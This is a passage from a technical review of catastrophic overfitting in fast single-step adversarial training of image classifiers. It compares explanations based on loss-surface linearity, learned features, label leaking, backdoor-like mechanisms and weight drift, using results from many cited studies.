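Following the gradient helps a lot even when the goal is to classify noisy images well, and it helps relatively more at larger radii. Part of the gain may come from a wider search over settings. The row for 1.75 covers every l∞ perturbation of up to 8/255, the usual budget, so the best of these classifiers is provably robust on about a quarter of the images at that budget. N-FGSM scored 45% under AutoAttack at the same budget in You and Lee's tests and 48% in Pan and Yao's benchmark, but neither score is proven to hold against other attacks.

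The number of noise samples matters more for a voting classifier than it did for backward smoothing. Networks trained with more samples per attack tended to have higher certified accuracy. When Salman and colleagues attacked trained classifiers, using a single sample was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base network, and the attack kept improving up to 128 samples. One noisy gradient is therefore a poor estimate of the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is another reason to doubt that FGSM-RS works by following a smoothed loss.

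The simplest form of Salman and colleagues' training method is nearly the same as N-FGSM, which appeared almost three years later. With one noise sample, the loss of the average equals the average loss. If the attack also has only one step, the method adds noise to the image, computes the gradient at the noisy image, takes a full step, and trains on the result without removing or clipping the noise. Their ImageNet networks included this one-step version. It differs from N-FGSM in using Gaussian noise and a step of fixed l2 length instead of a sign step.

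The resemblance ends after training, because an N-FGSM network classifies each image once, without noise, and so has to be robust by itself. Adversarially training the base network alone also isn't enough for certified smoothing. Salman and colleagues found that it gave noticeably lower certified accuracy at every radius than training against the smoothed classifier.

The noise in fast adversarial training is also far too small for a vote to protect the network. N-FGSM's default noise at a budget of 8/255 has a standard deviation of 0.036. Even if the network gave the same answer on 100,000 copies of an input with Gaussian noise of that size, the certified radius would be about 0.14, a twelfth of the maximum length of an l∞ attack at this budget.

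## Why does robustness sometimes vanish within one epoch?

If one gradient step is enough because the loss is nearly linear around each image, then losing that linearity should make FGSM training fail, and restoring it should prevent the failure. Catastrophic overfitting is a good test of both predictions because it happens quickly enough to see what else changes at the same time.

In one CIFAR-10 run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero around epoch 23. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 at the same time, and the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped similarly.

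With an alignment of 0.05, the gradient at an image barely predicts the gradient elsewhere within the perturbation budget. On ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255, by contrast, alignment declined gradually and robustness did not collapse. A slow loss of alignment therefore seems harmless, at least up to a point.

### One filter can be enough

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect. It had four 3 × 3 filters, a ReLU, and a single layer that turned the results into class scores. When they trained it with FGSM at 10/255, its robustness collapsed around epoch 6, in the same pattern as the ResNet-18's. The PGD loss grew about tenfold while the FGSM loss fell.

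After the collapse, one of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, a standard edge detector. A simple Laplace filter multiplies a pixel by four and subtracts its four neighbours. In a smooth part of an image, the result is close to zero because the five pixels are nearly equal. Random noise doesn't cancel like this, because each pixel gets a different amount. Uniform noise of up to 10 brightness levels typically changes the filter's output by about 26 levels. The same noise typically changes the plain sum of the five pixels by only about 13 levels, out of a total of several hundred.

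In the collapsed network, the Laplace-like filter's output was below zero for most patches of a clean image, so its ReLU was mostly off. A little noise switched it on at nearly half of the patches. For a network with a single filter, gradient alignment is

Σ uᵢ²aᵢbᵢ / √( Σ uᵢ²aᵢ · Σ uᵢ²bᵢ )

Here aᵢ is 1 if the filter is on at patch i of the clean image and 0 otherwise, bᵢ is the same for the noisy image, and uᵢ is the weight that connects patch i to the output. Suppose the weights are equal, the filter is on at 1% of the clean patches and 50% of the noisy ones, and half of the original 1% stay on. The alignment is then 0.005/√(0.01 × 0.5), or about 0.07. For an ordinary filter that is on at half the patches in each image, with 95% of those patches the same in both, it is 0.95.

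When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the Laplace-like filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. So a single filter can destroy linearity, and collapse can happen even in a small, shallow network. The experiment is less informative about robustness, because making a collapsed network's loss surface more linear doesn't by itself make its gradients small. In deep networks, they couldn't identify particular filters as the cause.

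### Robust at the trained distance but not closer in

In deep networks, researchers have looked at the shape of the loss surface instead. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, found that a collapsed network can classify an image correctly at both ends of the FGSM step but misclassify it somewhere in between. They call this decision boundary distortion. To measure it, they take the images that the network classifies correctly at both ends, test 100 points along each step, and calculate the share of images with at least one mistake.

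In a network trained with FGSM-RS at 8/255 for 200 epochs, distortion appeared at epoch 22, the same epoch in which accuracy under seven-step PGD collapsed. The distortion disappeared around epoch 45, and the network immediately became robust again. At about epoch 72, the distortion returned and the network permanently lost its robustness. Networks trained with two-step PGD or with TRADES never showed distortion.

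Teymourian and colleagues call the same pattern "epsilon overfitting", because the network has adapted to one size of perturbation. For example, the FGSM-trained network from earlier classified 91% of images correctly at 5/255 but only 38% at 3/255. In another collapsed network, they also tested steps away from higher loss, marked with a minus sign. Accuracy was low at 2/255 and −6/255 but high at 6/255 and −2/255, so the loss surface was wavy on both sides of the image. Training with a larger budget moved the peak in FGSM accuracy to a larger perturbation size.

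Collapsed networks have similar loss surfaces across datasets. Teymourian and colleagues plotted these surfaces for CIFAR-10 and two sets of medical images, and in each case the loss had a bump close to the image and flattened out further along the FGSM direction. Networks without adversarial training also had jagged surfaces, but with no common pattern. Li and Yu also found a distorted interval in an FGSM-trained network, and a much flatter surface in one trained with their linearity penalty.

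### What fails first

Kim and colleagues blame the fixed size of the FGSM step and not its direction. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli have evidence against this. They restarted an FGSM run one epoch before its collapse and tested the network batch by batch, with 196 batches to an epoch:

1. Until batch 140, the network was robust, and long FGSM steps did more damage than short ones.
2. Between batches 140 and 392, accuracy under PGD-10 fell to zero. Accuracy rose for FGSM steps of 20%, 60% and 100% of the full length, and ended up almost the same for all three.
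3. After batch 392, accuracy under the 20% step began to fall, while the longer steps stayed harmless. The input gradient also grew quickly.

Epsilon overfitting therefore appeared only after the network had lost its robustness. In the second stage, perturbations along the FGSM direction did little damage at any tested length, although PGD could find adversarial examples elsewhere. These results come from one run with three step lengths, which could have missed a narrow interval where the network was weak. However, detailed plots for one image at batches 240 and 360 also show no weakness along the FGSM direction.

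Collapse can happen even when the step length isn't fixed. In a second experiment, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a network on a one-step version of DeepFool, which uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary and steps just past it, so the step length differs from image to image. At 8/255, this training also collapsed, though slowly, from about epoch 36 to epoch 65.

The collapsed network trained with DeepFool had no weak interval closer to the original image than its training examples. Longer steps still did more damage than shorter ones, but DeepFool's steps had become too short. This is probably because DeepFool divides by the size of the gradient, so it underestimates the distance to the decision boundary if the loss becomes very steep right next to the image.

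Epsilon overfitting is thus a common form of collapse, but not the only one. In both the FGSM and DeepFool collapses, the gradient at the image stopped being a good guide to the region around it, as the local-linearity account predicts.

### Straightening the surface

GradAlign is the most direct test of this account. It adds the penalty λ · (1 − gradient alignment) to the FGSM training loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Computing the penalty's gradient requires differentiating through another gradient (double backpropagation), which makes training about three times slower than FGSM.

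GradAlign prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried. The largest was 32/255, where clean accuracy was only 23%, so that result is a test of stability with no practical use. Training for 200 epochs at 8/255 didn't cause a collapse either. On SVHN at 8/255, GradAlign reached 42.1% robust accuracy, while FGSM and FGSM-RS both ended at about zero. Some runs still collapsed when the penalty was too weak.

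The GradAlign penalty helps only when training would otherwise collapse. Two-step PGD training at 16/255 averaged 9.9% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 14 points because some runs collapsed. Adding GradAlign raised the average to 29.8%, with little variation between runs. At 8/255, two-step PGD doesn't collapse, and adding GradAlign changed its robust accuracy from 48.4% to 47.8%. If GradAlign made networks more robust in general, it should have helped at both perturbation budgets.

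ELLE straightens the surface without double backpropagation, but Teymourian and colleagues found that it still took twice as long to train as their own method, SORA, and used three times as much memory. ELLE's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 40.6%, slightly lower than GradAlign's 42.5%.

ELLE is also less reliable, as its uneven results in the FastAT Benchmark suggest. ELLE's penalty has no upper limit, and on a wide network it sometimes became too large for the computer to represent, which ruined the run. A cosine penalty like GradAlign's can't grow this way.

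A straighter loss surface seems to help on the medical images of PathMNIST if the penalty is strong enough. ELLE reached 40.5% accuracy under PGD-10 at its default strength and 44.2% with a penalty sixteen times stronger. Teymourian and colleagues tried GradAlign with five values of λ from 0.2 to 1.0, and accuracy never exceeded 8.7%. They conclude that the problem goes deeper than tuning, but the search may have stopped too early, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion needed a λ of 2.5 for SVHN at the same budget.

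### Changing where the attack lands

Another approach leaves the loss surface alone and makes the attack better at finding its weak spots. Kim and colleagues check several points along the FGSM-RS step before choosing one to train on:

1. Compute the perturbation with one gradient step, as usual.
2. Run the network on c evenly spaced points along the way to the full perturbation.
3. Train on the nearest point that the network gets wrong, or on the full perturbation if it gets them all right.

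If the network already misclassifies the starting image, the method trains on the clean image. The extra checks take only forward passes and don't need the memory that a backward pass would. These are the results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 200 epochs, with c = 3:

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD-50 (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
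| FGSM-RS | 84.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Checking three points | 87.7 | 33.9 | 32.3 | 3.9 |
| GradAlign | 83.9 | 31.7 | 30.9 | 13.6 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 86.6 | 36.0 | 34.8 | 4.5 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 84.4 | 40.5 | 39.4 | 11.1 |

The check added 22% to the training time of FGSM-RS and prevented the collapse. The robust accuracies are all low compared with those from shorter runs, probably because of robust overfitting. The method looks less favorable against two-step PGD, which was two points more robust and took only 36 minutes longer.

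Kim and colleagues' method starts with short perturbations, because an untrained network gets most images wrong, and lengthens them as the network improves. This gradual increase does not prevent collapse by itself. When they trained a network with FGSM-RS and set the budget in each epoch to the average perturbation size from their own method, it still collapsed. The perturbation size therefore has to suit each image.

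Checking along a single line may not be enough, though. Li and Yu call this method SSAT, and a method of that name scored 13 points lower against AutoAttack than against PGD-50 in the FastAT Benchmark. If it is the same method, its networks can still have masked gradients in directions the check doesn't cover.

SORA estimates the right distance instead of searching for it. As described earlier, it uses the change in slope along the attack step to set the maximum step for the next batch, and it needs no more passes through the network than FGSM. Each pixel value then gets its own random step between zero and that maximum.

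On CIFAR-10, SORA reached 43.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as N-FGSM. The adaptive rule can't explain this result, because it hardly ever shortened the step. With the default settings, it does so only when the slope falls by more than about a third along the step. The result must come mostly from the random start and random step lengths.

PathMNIST is a better test of the rule because SORA adjusted its steps constantly on this dataset. When Teymourian and colleagues removed the rule, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. When they removed only the random step lengths, accuracy barely changed, at 45.4%. This is good evidence that overshooting contributes to collapse on these images.

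SORA's advantage over other methods is less certain because Teymourian and colleagues chose two of its settings on PathMNIST, while the other methods in their main comparison used settings that suit CIFAR. Raising one of those two settings, the constant that scales the step, from 0.02 to 0.05 cut accuracy from 45.6% to 19.9%. When they also tuned ELLE for PathMNIST, it came within about 1.5 percentage points of SORA.

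### Is lost linearity the cause or a symptom?

In the FGSM run described earlier, PertAlign and gradient alignment both began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. This timing suggests that losing local linearity causes the collapse, but something else could cause first one and then the other. The results for GradAlign and ELLE are stronger evidence, because both methods act on linearity and prevent collapse.

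However, Kim and colleagues' method also prevents collapse without penalising curvature, and its distortion stayed at zero throughout training. PGD training doesn't penalise curvature either, and its surfaces also stay fairly straight. Ordinary weight updates seem to be enough to remove the weak spots when the attack keeps finding them.

This points to a feedback loop. Suppose the loss surface bends slightly, so that the FGSM step misses the region of highest loss. The next weight update lowers the loss where the step landed, but not in the region the step missed. The bend can then grow, which makes the next attack even weaker. Teymourian and colleagues describe a late stage of this process, in which the attacked images have a lower loss than the originals and training on them distorts the surface further.

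In such a loop, a less linear loss surface makes the attack fail, and training on the failed attack makes the surface even less linear. This would explain why collapse is so fast, and why either making the surface more linear or improving the attack helps. It may also explain how Kim and colleagues' FGSM-RS network recovered for more than twenty epochs, since a random start can occasionally carry the attack into a region it would otherwise miss.

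The loop doesn't explain what first bends the surface. Three of the runs above used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and they first collapsed at epochs 13, 22 and 23. Their learning-rate schedules differed, and one used a random start, but the local-linearity account doesn't predict when each run collapsed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion see a parallel with evidence that gradient descent learns simple functions before more complex ones. That might explain why collapse follows a long period of successful training, but not why FGSM training comes to favour a filter that amplifies noise.

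## Do learned features explain the gain and the collapse?

The loss surface has to become more curved before FGSM training can collapse, and the data may cause that curvature. Images contain patterns that are easy to learn and predict the label well, but that an attacker can easily erase. A network that can lower its training loss with these patterns alone may stop using the harder-to-learn patterns that made it robust.

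### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the image looks. They scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature can be:

- useful, if the average of y · f(x) is at least some positive number ρ
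- robust, if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image
- useful but non-robust, if it predicts the label on clean images but not on attacked ones.

For a linear feature f(x) = w · x, an attacker can lower y · f(x) by at most ε‖w‖₁, so the feature is robust if ρ is larger than ε‖w‖₁. With ε = 8/255, pixel values from 0 to 1, and ρ = 0.5, the attack lowers the average of y · f(x) to 0.34 if ‖w‖₁ is 5. If ‖w‖₁ is 50, the average falls to −1.07, and the feature points to the wrong class.

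Ordinary training uses both robust and non-robust features, because its loss depends only on how useful they are for predicting the label. Adversarial training penalises the non-robust features, and one FGSM step is enough to do this when the features are linear.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by changing the training images. They adjusted the pixels of a randomly chosen image until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same internal features for it as for a second image, then gave it the second image's label. Ordinary training on a set of these images, without attacks, gave good robust accuracy on the normal test set. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, training on them gave good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

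In another experiment, they perturbed each image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, every label in the new training set looks wrong. Networks trained on it still classified normal test images well, so the perturbations must contain patterns that predict the class in normal images.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples don't all have to come from such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

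### Adding a pattern to the images

It is hard to tell which features in real photographs are non-robust. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, got around this by adding their own. They changed each CIFAR-10 image x with label y to

x + β · v(y)

where v(y) is a fixed pattern for each class, with every entry either 1 or −1. The strength β is therefore the amount by which the pattern changes each pixel. The patterns consist of broad light and dark areas, which overlap with the content of natural images.

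They then trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM. At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, this works on the unmodified images. With the patterns added, the outcome depended on β:

- When β was far below ε, robust accuracy was about the same as without the patterns.
- When β was close to ε, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.
- When β was far above ε, robust accuracy was high, because the patterns alone were enough to resist the attack.

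A simplified case with two classes shows why the middle range of β is different. Let κ be the most that an image's own content can weaken the pattern's signal. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proved that a linear classifier using only the pattern gets every clean image right if β exceeds κ, but resists only perturbations with an l2 length up to β − κ. If κ is 3 and ε is 6, the pattern is enough for clean accuracy once β exceeds 3, but enough for robustness only once β reaches 9. Between those values, a robust network has to use the image's own content as well.

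They induced the same collapse on CIFAR-100, SVHN, Tiny-ImageNet and a 100-class version of ImageNet, and with a wider network. Random patterns also induced it. On the ImageNet images, even PGD could no longer find adversarial examples after the collapse, although AutoAttack could.

### What the network learns before and after

To find out which features a network used, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested it on three sets of images: one with the patterns added as in training, one with no patterns, and one with the patterns swapped between classes. A network that relies on the patterns should fail on the swapped set, while one that ignores them should do equally well on all three. These are the results for clean accuracy with β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255:

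| Training | Same patterns | No patterns | Swapped patterns | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nearly perfect | Chance level | Near zero | Patterns |
| PGD | High | Lower, but above chance | Lower, but above chance | Both |
| FGSM, before collapse | Similar to PGD | Similar to PGD | Similar to PGD | Both |
| FGSM, after collapse | High | Falls | Falls | Patterns |

The FGSM run collapsed around epoch 8. Until then, its perturbations partly matched the added patterns, so a single step could perturb a feature that the network relied on. Afterwards, they matched the patterns no better than random vectors, even though the network now depended on the patterns almost entirely. Because the attack no longer perturbed those features, nothing in training pushed the network to keep the harder ones.

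### Curvature rises in two phases

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tracked the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 100 training images. It rose steeply under both FGSM and PGD training during the first epochs. Around epoch 8, it levelled off under PGD but rose sharply under FGSM, ending about 100 times higher. The same two phases appeared on unmodified CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where FGSM training also collapses.

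They think the early rise happens because the network needs to be more non-linear to combine the patterns with the image content. To test this, they removed whatever in each image overlapped with the patterns, so that the two were orthogonal, and then added the patterns. Training then did not collapse at any combination of β and ε they tried, and curvature stayed low under both FGSM and PGD. The network used only the image when β was below ε and only the pattern when β was above it.

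They also checked how much the networks had learned about the images themselves by training a simple classifier on each network's internal features to label images without patterns. With PGD training, the classifier's accuracy rose along with the curvature. With FGSM training, accuracy rose at first and fell after the collapse. In the orthogonal control, accuracy stayed low.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues put these results together into a causal chain:

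1. To become robust, the network combines easy non-robust features with harder robust ones.
2. Combining them makes the network more non-linear, which raises the curvature of the loss.
3. The higher curvature makes FGSM fail. The network can then reach a low training loss with the easy features alone, and it loses the robust ones.

The experiments clearly show that a feature in the data can cause collapse, because adding the pattern was the only change. The control is good evidence that the pattern has to interact with the image. It is weaker evidence about curvature, because a strong orthogonal pattern can make the network very confident, which by itself makes the loss look flat. Measuring normalised curvature would have helped to rule this out.

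### Does robustness need some curvature?

CURE makes networks more robust by lowering curvature, but here curvature rises as the network becomes robust. Some rise is unsurprising, since an untrained network's output barely depends on the image. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also proved that for some data, a robust classifier has to be more non-linear than an accurate one.

In their construction, each input is a number and a string of bits. The number is above a threshold for one class and below it for the other, so a linear classifier can be perfectly accurate. Some inputs lie within ε of the threshold, so an attacker can push them across it. For these, the parity of certain bits (whether their sum is odd or even) also gives the right label. The rest lie between 2ε and 3ε from the threshold, and for them the parity gives the wrong label.

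A robust classifier can use the parity within ε of the threshold and the number everywhere else. An attacker who moves the number by less than ε can push a nearby input across the threshold, but the parity still gives the right answer. An input further away never gets close enough to the threshold for the classifier to use the misleading parity. No linear classifier can do this, because parity is highly non-linear.

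Flatness can therefore only be part of the explanation for robustness. A network may need some curvature to combine features, but not so much that the attack fails. This fits the results of Yu and colleagues, who found that networks were more robust when their activation functions had a moderate second derivative than when the functions were very straight or very curved. It also fits the results of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, who added GradAlign or noise to FGSM training on the images with patterns. Both methods prevented collapse and kept curvature low, but at some pattern strengths they needed stronger settings than usual.

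### Removing fine detail

Removing features from the images can also prevent collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images after applying a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes.

| Training method and budget | Robust accuracy, original images (%) | Robust accuracy, filtered images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 0.0 | 47.0 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 50.6 | 49.7 |
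| FGSM, 16/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 29.2 | 28.4 |

At 8/255, filtering made plain FGSM training about as effective as GradAlign, and removing only a few of the highest frequencies was enough. Clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.1%, about the same as with PGD training. At 16/255, no amount of filtering helped. When tested, a related method that puts low-pass filters inside the network showed the same pattern, with 45.9% robust accuracy at 8/255 and zero at 16/255.

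CIFAR-10 has many non-robust features in its fine detail, partly because its creators shrank the images from larger ones. The result at 8/255 suggests that these features contribute to collapse on real images. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suspect that at 16/255, some of the coarser features that survive filtering also stop being robust. Fine detail can't be the only cause of collapse, because the patterns in their main experiment were also coarse.

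### Features shared between classes

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) divides features differently, into those that belong to one class and those that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help a network tell cars and trucks from frogs, but not cars from trucks.

To measure how much a network uses features shared between classes, Wei and colleagues calculate how much each internal feature contributes to a class's score on adversarial examples of that class. They then take the cosine similarity of these contributions for every pair of classes and add up the positive values. With ten classes, the total can be at most 90. In a multi-step training run at 8/255, it was 16.7 at epoch 10, 25.6 when the network was most robust, and 9.0 at the end, after robust overfitting. In a fast training run,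 it fell to 2.1 after the collapse.

Wei and colleagues conclude that forgetting shared features is an underlying mechanism of catastrophic overfitting, but their evidence is only correlational. They measure feature contributions on adversarial examples, and almost any failure that makes a network misclassify those examples would change those measurements. A better test would be to preserve the shared features during FGSM training and see whether the network's robustness still collapses.

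In a toy model with three classes, they prove that using shared features improves robustness, and that adversarial training drops these features when the budget is large enough. But the model is linear and the proof assumes exact attacks, so it can't show why one-step training collapses at a budget where PGD training succeeds.

### Label information in the perturbation

The shortcut may also come from the attack itself, if the network uses the perturbation to predict the label. Kurakin and colleagues called this "label leaking" and advised testers to compute the perturbation from the network's predicted label instead of the true one.

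He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, call the effect self-fitting. They took collapsed networks and computed FGSM perturbations for randomly chosen labels. Such a perturbation should make the chosen label less likely, so a network that hasn't collapsed should predict it less than 10% of the time. A collapsed network trained at 16/255 predicted it more than 90% of the time, and at 8/255 the figure peaked at about 40%.

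This is compatible with Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' finding that the perturbations after collapse no longer resemble the added patterns. They describe these perturbations as meaningless, but a perturbation can be unrelated to anything in the images and still contain a signal that the network has learned to recognise.

He and colleagues also found where a collapsed ResNet-18 processed this signal. They removed the channel whose output varied most among the 64 in its first layer. Accuracy under FGSM fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy rose from 75.9% to 76.3%. In a network that had not collapsed, removing the most variable channel lowered FGSM accuracy by only 2.6 points.

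The collapsed network was still vulnerable to PGD after losing the channel. But when He and colleagues resumed FGSM training, it quickly became robust again and stayed robust for some epochs before collapsing once more. This is causal evidence, not just a correlation, and it shows that the channel was making the training attack harmless. It doesn't show what created the channel. Accuracy on the random labels rose gradually after the collapse began, so the network may have learned to recognise labels because the attack had already failed, rather than caused the failure by recognising them.

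More attack steps don't always prevent collapse. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, He and colleagues saw collapse in PGD training when the step size was 12/255 or larger, even when they used more steps. Starting each FGSM step from a seven-step PGD perturbation didn't prevent it either, though the network sometimes regained robustness for a while.

*Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, which introduced LIET in 2025, showed that the label signal can carry over from one image to another. After a collapse at 16/255, the FGSM perturbation for a class was computed on a plain grey image and added to other images. It made that class more likely for 82% of them and the top prediction for 44%. At 8/255, the figures were 54% and 11%, about what we would expect if the perturbation had no consistent effect.

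LIET computes such a perturbation for each class and randomly adds it to or subtracts it from the training images before the attack. At 16/255, it reached 25.2% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, against 22.5% for N-FGSM and zero for FGSM-RS. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the random perturbations also act as noise. LIET also softens the labels and penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and these changes could help for other reasons.

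### Collapse as a backdoor

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of collapse in *Catastrophic Overfitting* by comparing a network's internal features on clean and adversarial images. A 2026 paper with the same lead author, *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argues that a collapsed network has one pathway for images and another for perturbations, much like a network with a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that an attacker plants by adding a small trigger to some of the training images, so that the network later gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears.

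If learned features explain the gain and the collapse, the perturbations for each class should share a common trigger. The paper tests this by keeping a running average of each class's perturbations and adding a penalty when a new perturbation is too close to that average. At 16/255, FGSM-RS with the penalty ended training with 34.0% accuracy under PGD-10 and 14.8% under AutoAttack, compared with zero on both without the penalty.

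Penalising the perturbations intervenes on the proposed cause, so it gives better evidence than a correlation. But it also changes the input gradients, and many penalties on those gradients prevent collapse. The paper's measurements also fit the trigger idea poorly. Perturbations for different classes were clearly separate in a healthy network and overlapped completely in a collapsed one, whereas strong triggers should have made them easier to tell apart. The paper accepts that the common trigger is only a small part of each perturbation.

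Methods for removing backdoors work on collapsed networks. One epoch of ordinary training on clean images made a collapsed network trainable again, although collapse tends to recur. Runs repaired this way ended at 34.4% accuracy under PGD-10. The paper also found that collapsed networks have a few unusually large weights, and that penalising these prevented collapse in all three runs.

The same weight penalty also worked on "unlearnable" images, which contain class-specific perturbations added so that networks learn those instead of the content. With perturbations of 6/255, the penalty raised accuracy on clean images from 10.1% to 86.5%, about the same as adversarial training. With perturbations of 8/255, accuracy reached only 46.6%. The penalty's success on both problems suggests that they have something in common, but it doesn't show that a trigger causes the collapse.

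### How far injected patterns speak for natural data

The added patterns are much simpler than the natural features in photographs. Each pattern is identical for every image in its class, predicts the label perfectly, and needs only a linear classifier to detect. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many natural non-robust features respond to small parts of robust ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a network may have no separate set of easy features to fall back on. But the overlap would give it more features to disentangle, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues think raises the curvature.

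Researchers also disagree about how useful natural non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as ordinary image features. It points out that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

The case for natural data therefore rests mainly on the filtering experiment and the matching rise in curvature. Differences between datasets add some support. At 6/255, plain FGSM training works on CIFAR-10 but collapses on SVHN and CIFAR-100, so the budget alone doesn't determine the outcome. Features might also explain why most fast methods do so badly on PathMNIST, but showing this would require identifying the features responsible.

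Filtering also lets us compare the feature account with the label-leak account. FGSM can still add fine detail to a filtered image, and a network should recognise this detail more easily because the image has none of its own. If a leaked label were enough to cause collapse at 8/255, filtering should not have prevented it.

At 16/255, filtering fails and the label signal is much stronger. Collapse may therefore have different main causes at the two budgets, with the images' own features mattering more at 8/255 and the label information in the perturbation more at 16/255. Testing collapsed networks trained on filtered images with random labels would help check this.

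## What does the path of the weights explain?

Training changes a network's weights a little with every batch, so each run traces a path through the space of possible weights. The explanations so far concern how the loss varies with the image, or which patterns the images contain. We can also ask where the weights move during a collapse and why they don't return. Pan argues that they drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss but destroys robustness.

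### A collapse within 100 batches

In the plain FGSM run on CIFAR-10 described earlier, Pan saved both the current weights and their running average every 100 batches around the collapse. These are the results for the current weights at the last checkpoint before the collapse and the first one after it:

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 (%) | 44 | 11 |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 73 | 80 |
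| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout, and their cosine stayed between 0.75 and 0.83.

The rise in clean accuracy makes sense if the attack has stopped working, because training on harmless perturbations is much like ordinary training. Training ends in gradient masking, which even a three-step attack fails to detect.

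In more frequent measurements on three random seeds, the cosine gave some warning, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy dropped. The drop itself took about 75 batches. An epoch has 383 batches at the usual size of 128 images, so anyone who tests the network once per epoch can miss the whole process.

Of the validation images that were robust at first, 16% permanently lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image did. These images had smaller margins between the correct class and the runner-up from the start (a median of 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the rest). The order in which images lost their robustness was partly the same in a second run, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

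### A flat path for the training loss

To see what lies between the robust and the collapsed weights, Pan tested points on the straight line from the averaged weights w̄ to the current weights w:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄)

Here α = 0 is the average and α = 1 is the current weights. Pan did this for twelve pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and computed a new FGSM attack at every point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every line. On the lines from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its value, and the steepest drop began at an α of about 0.6 to 0.8. The training loss was no lower at the collapsed end.

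Pan concludes that training exerts no restoring force. If v is the direction of the drift and η the learning rate, an average weight update moves the weights along v by

−η ∇L · v

where ∇L is now the gradient with respect to the weights. If the training loss barely changes along v, this is close to zero. The random choice of images in each batch still pushes the weights back and forth, and nothing in the loss brings them back.

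The loss may be less flat than a change of 7.5% makes it seem, because Pan's training uses strong label smoothing. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.4, the loss can't fall below about 1.44, and guessing gives 2.30. At a loss of 1.9, a change of 7.5% would be 0.14, or a sixth of the range between those two values.

It's also unclear whether the weights merely drift. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy under FGSM doubled when the network collapsed, which should lower the training loss a lot. Both observations can be right if the loss drops only after the robustness has gone. The weights would then drift across a flat stretch of the loss until they reached a slope, where training would push them further from the robust region.

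### Why the average stays robust

Pan's explanation for the averaged weights is that random drift cancels out over time. The informal proposition behind this is that after T steps, the expected squared distance the weights have drifted shrinks in proportion to 1/T for the averaged weights and grows in proportion to T for the current weights. These two claims need different assumptions. The first holds if the weights fluctuate around a fixed point, but then the current weights' displacement doesn't grow. If the weights follow a random walk, their displacement does grow, but a plain average over the path has about a third of the walk's variance, so the average drifts away too.

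Part of the effect is delay. Each new set of weights makes up only 0.05% of the running average, so 100 batches after a collapse, the collapsed weights account for just 5% of it. Their share reaches 60% after about 1,800 batches and 80% after about 3,200. If the current weights stayed where they were, the average would reach the steep part of the line about five to eight epochs after the collapse.

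In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 runs, the shortest delay before the average collapsed was six epochs, which fits this estimate. Delay alone can't easily explain the seven runs in which the average never collapsed, unless the current weights collapsed near the end of training or recovered. Averaging seems to give much less protection on CIFAR-100, where the average collapsed in all nine runs Pan could check, between 1 and 29 epochs after the current weights.

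### Finding the way back

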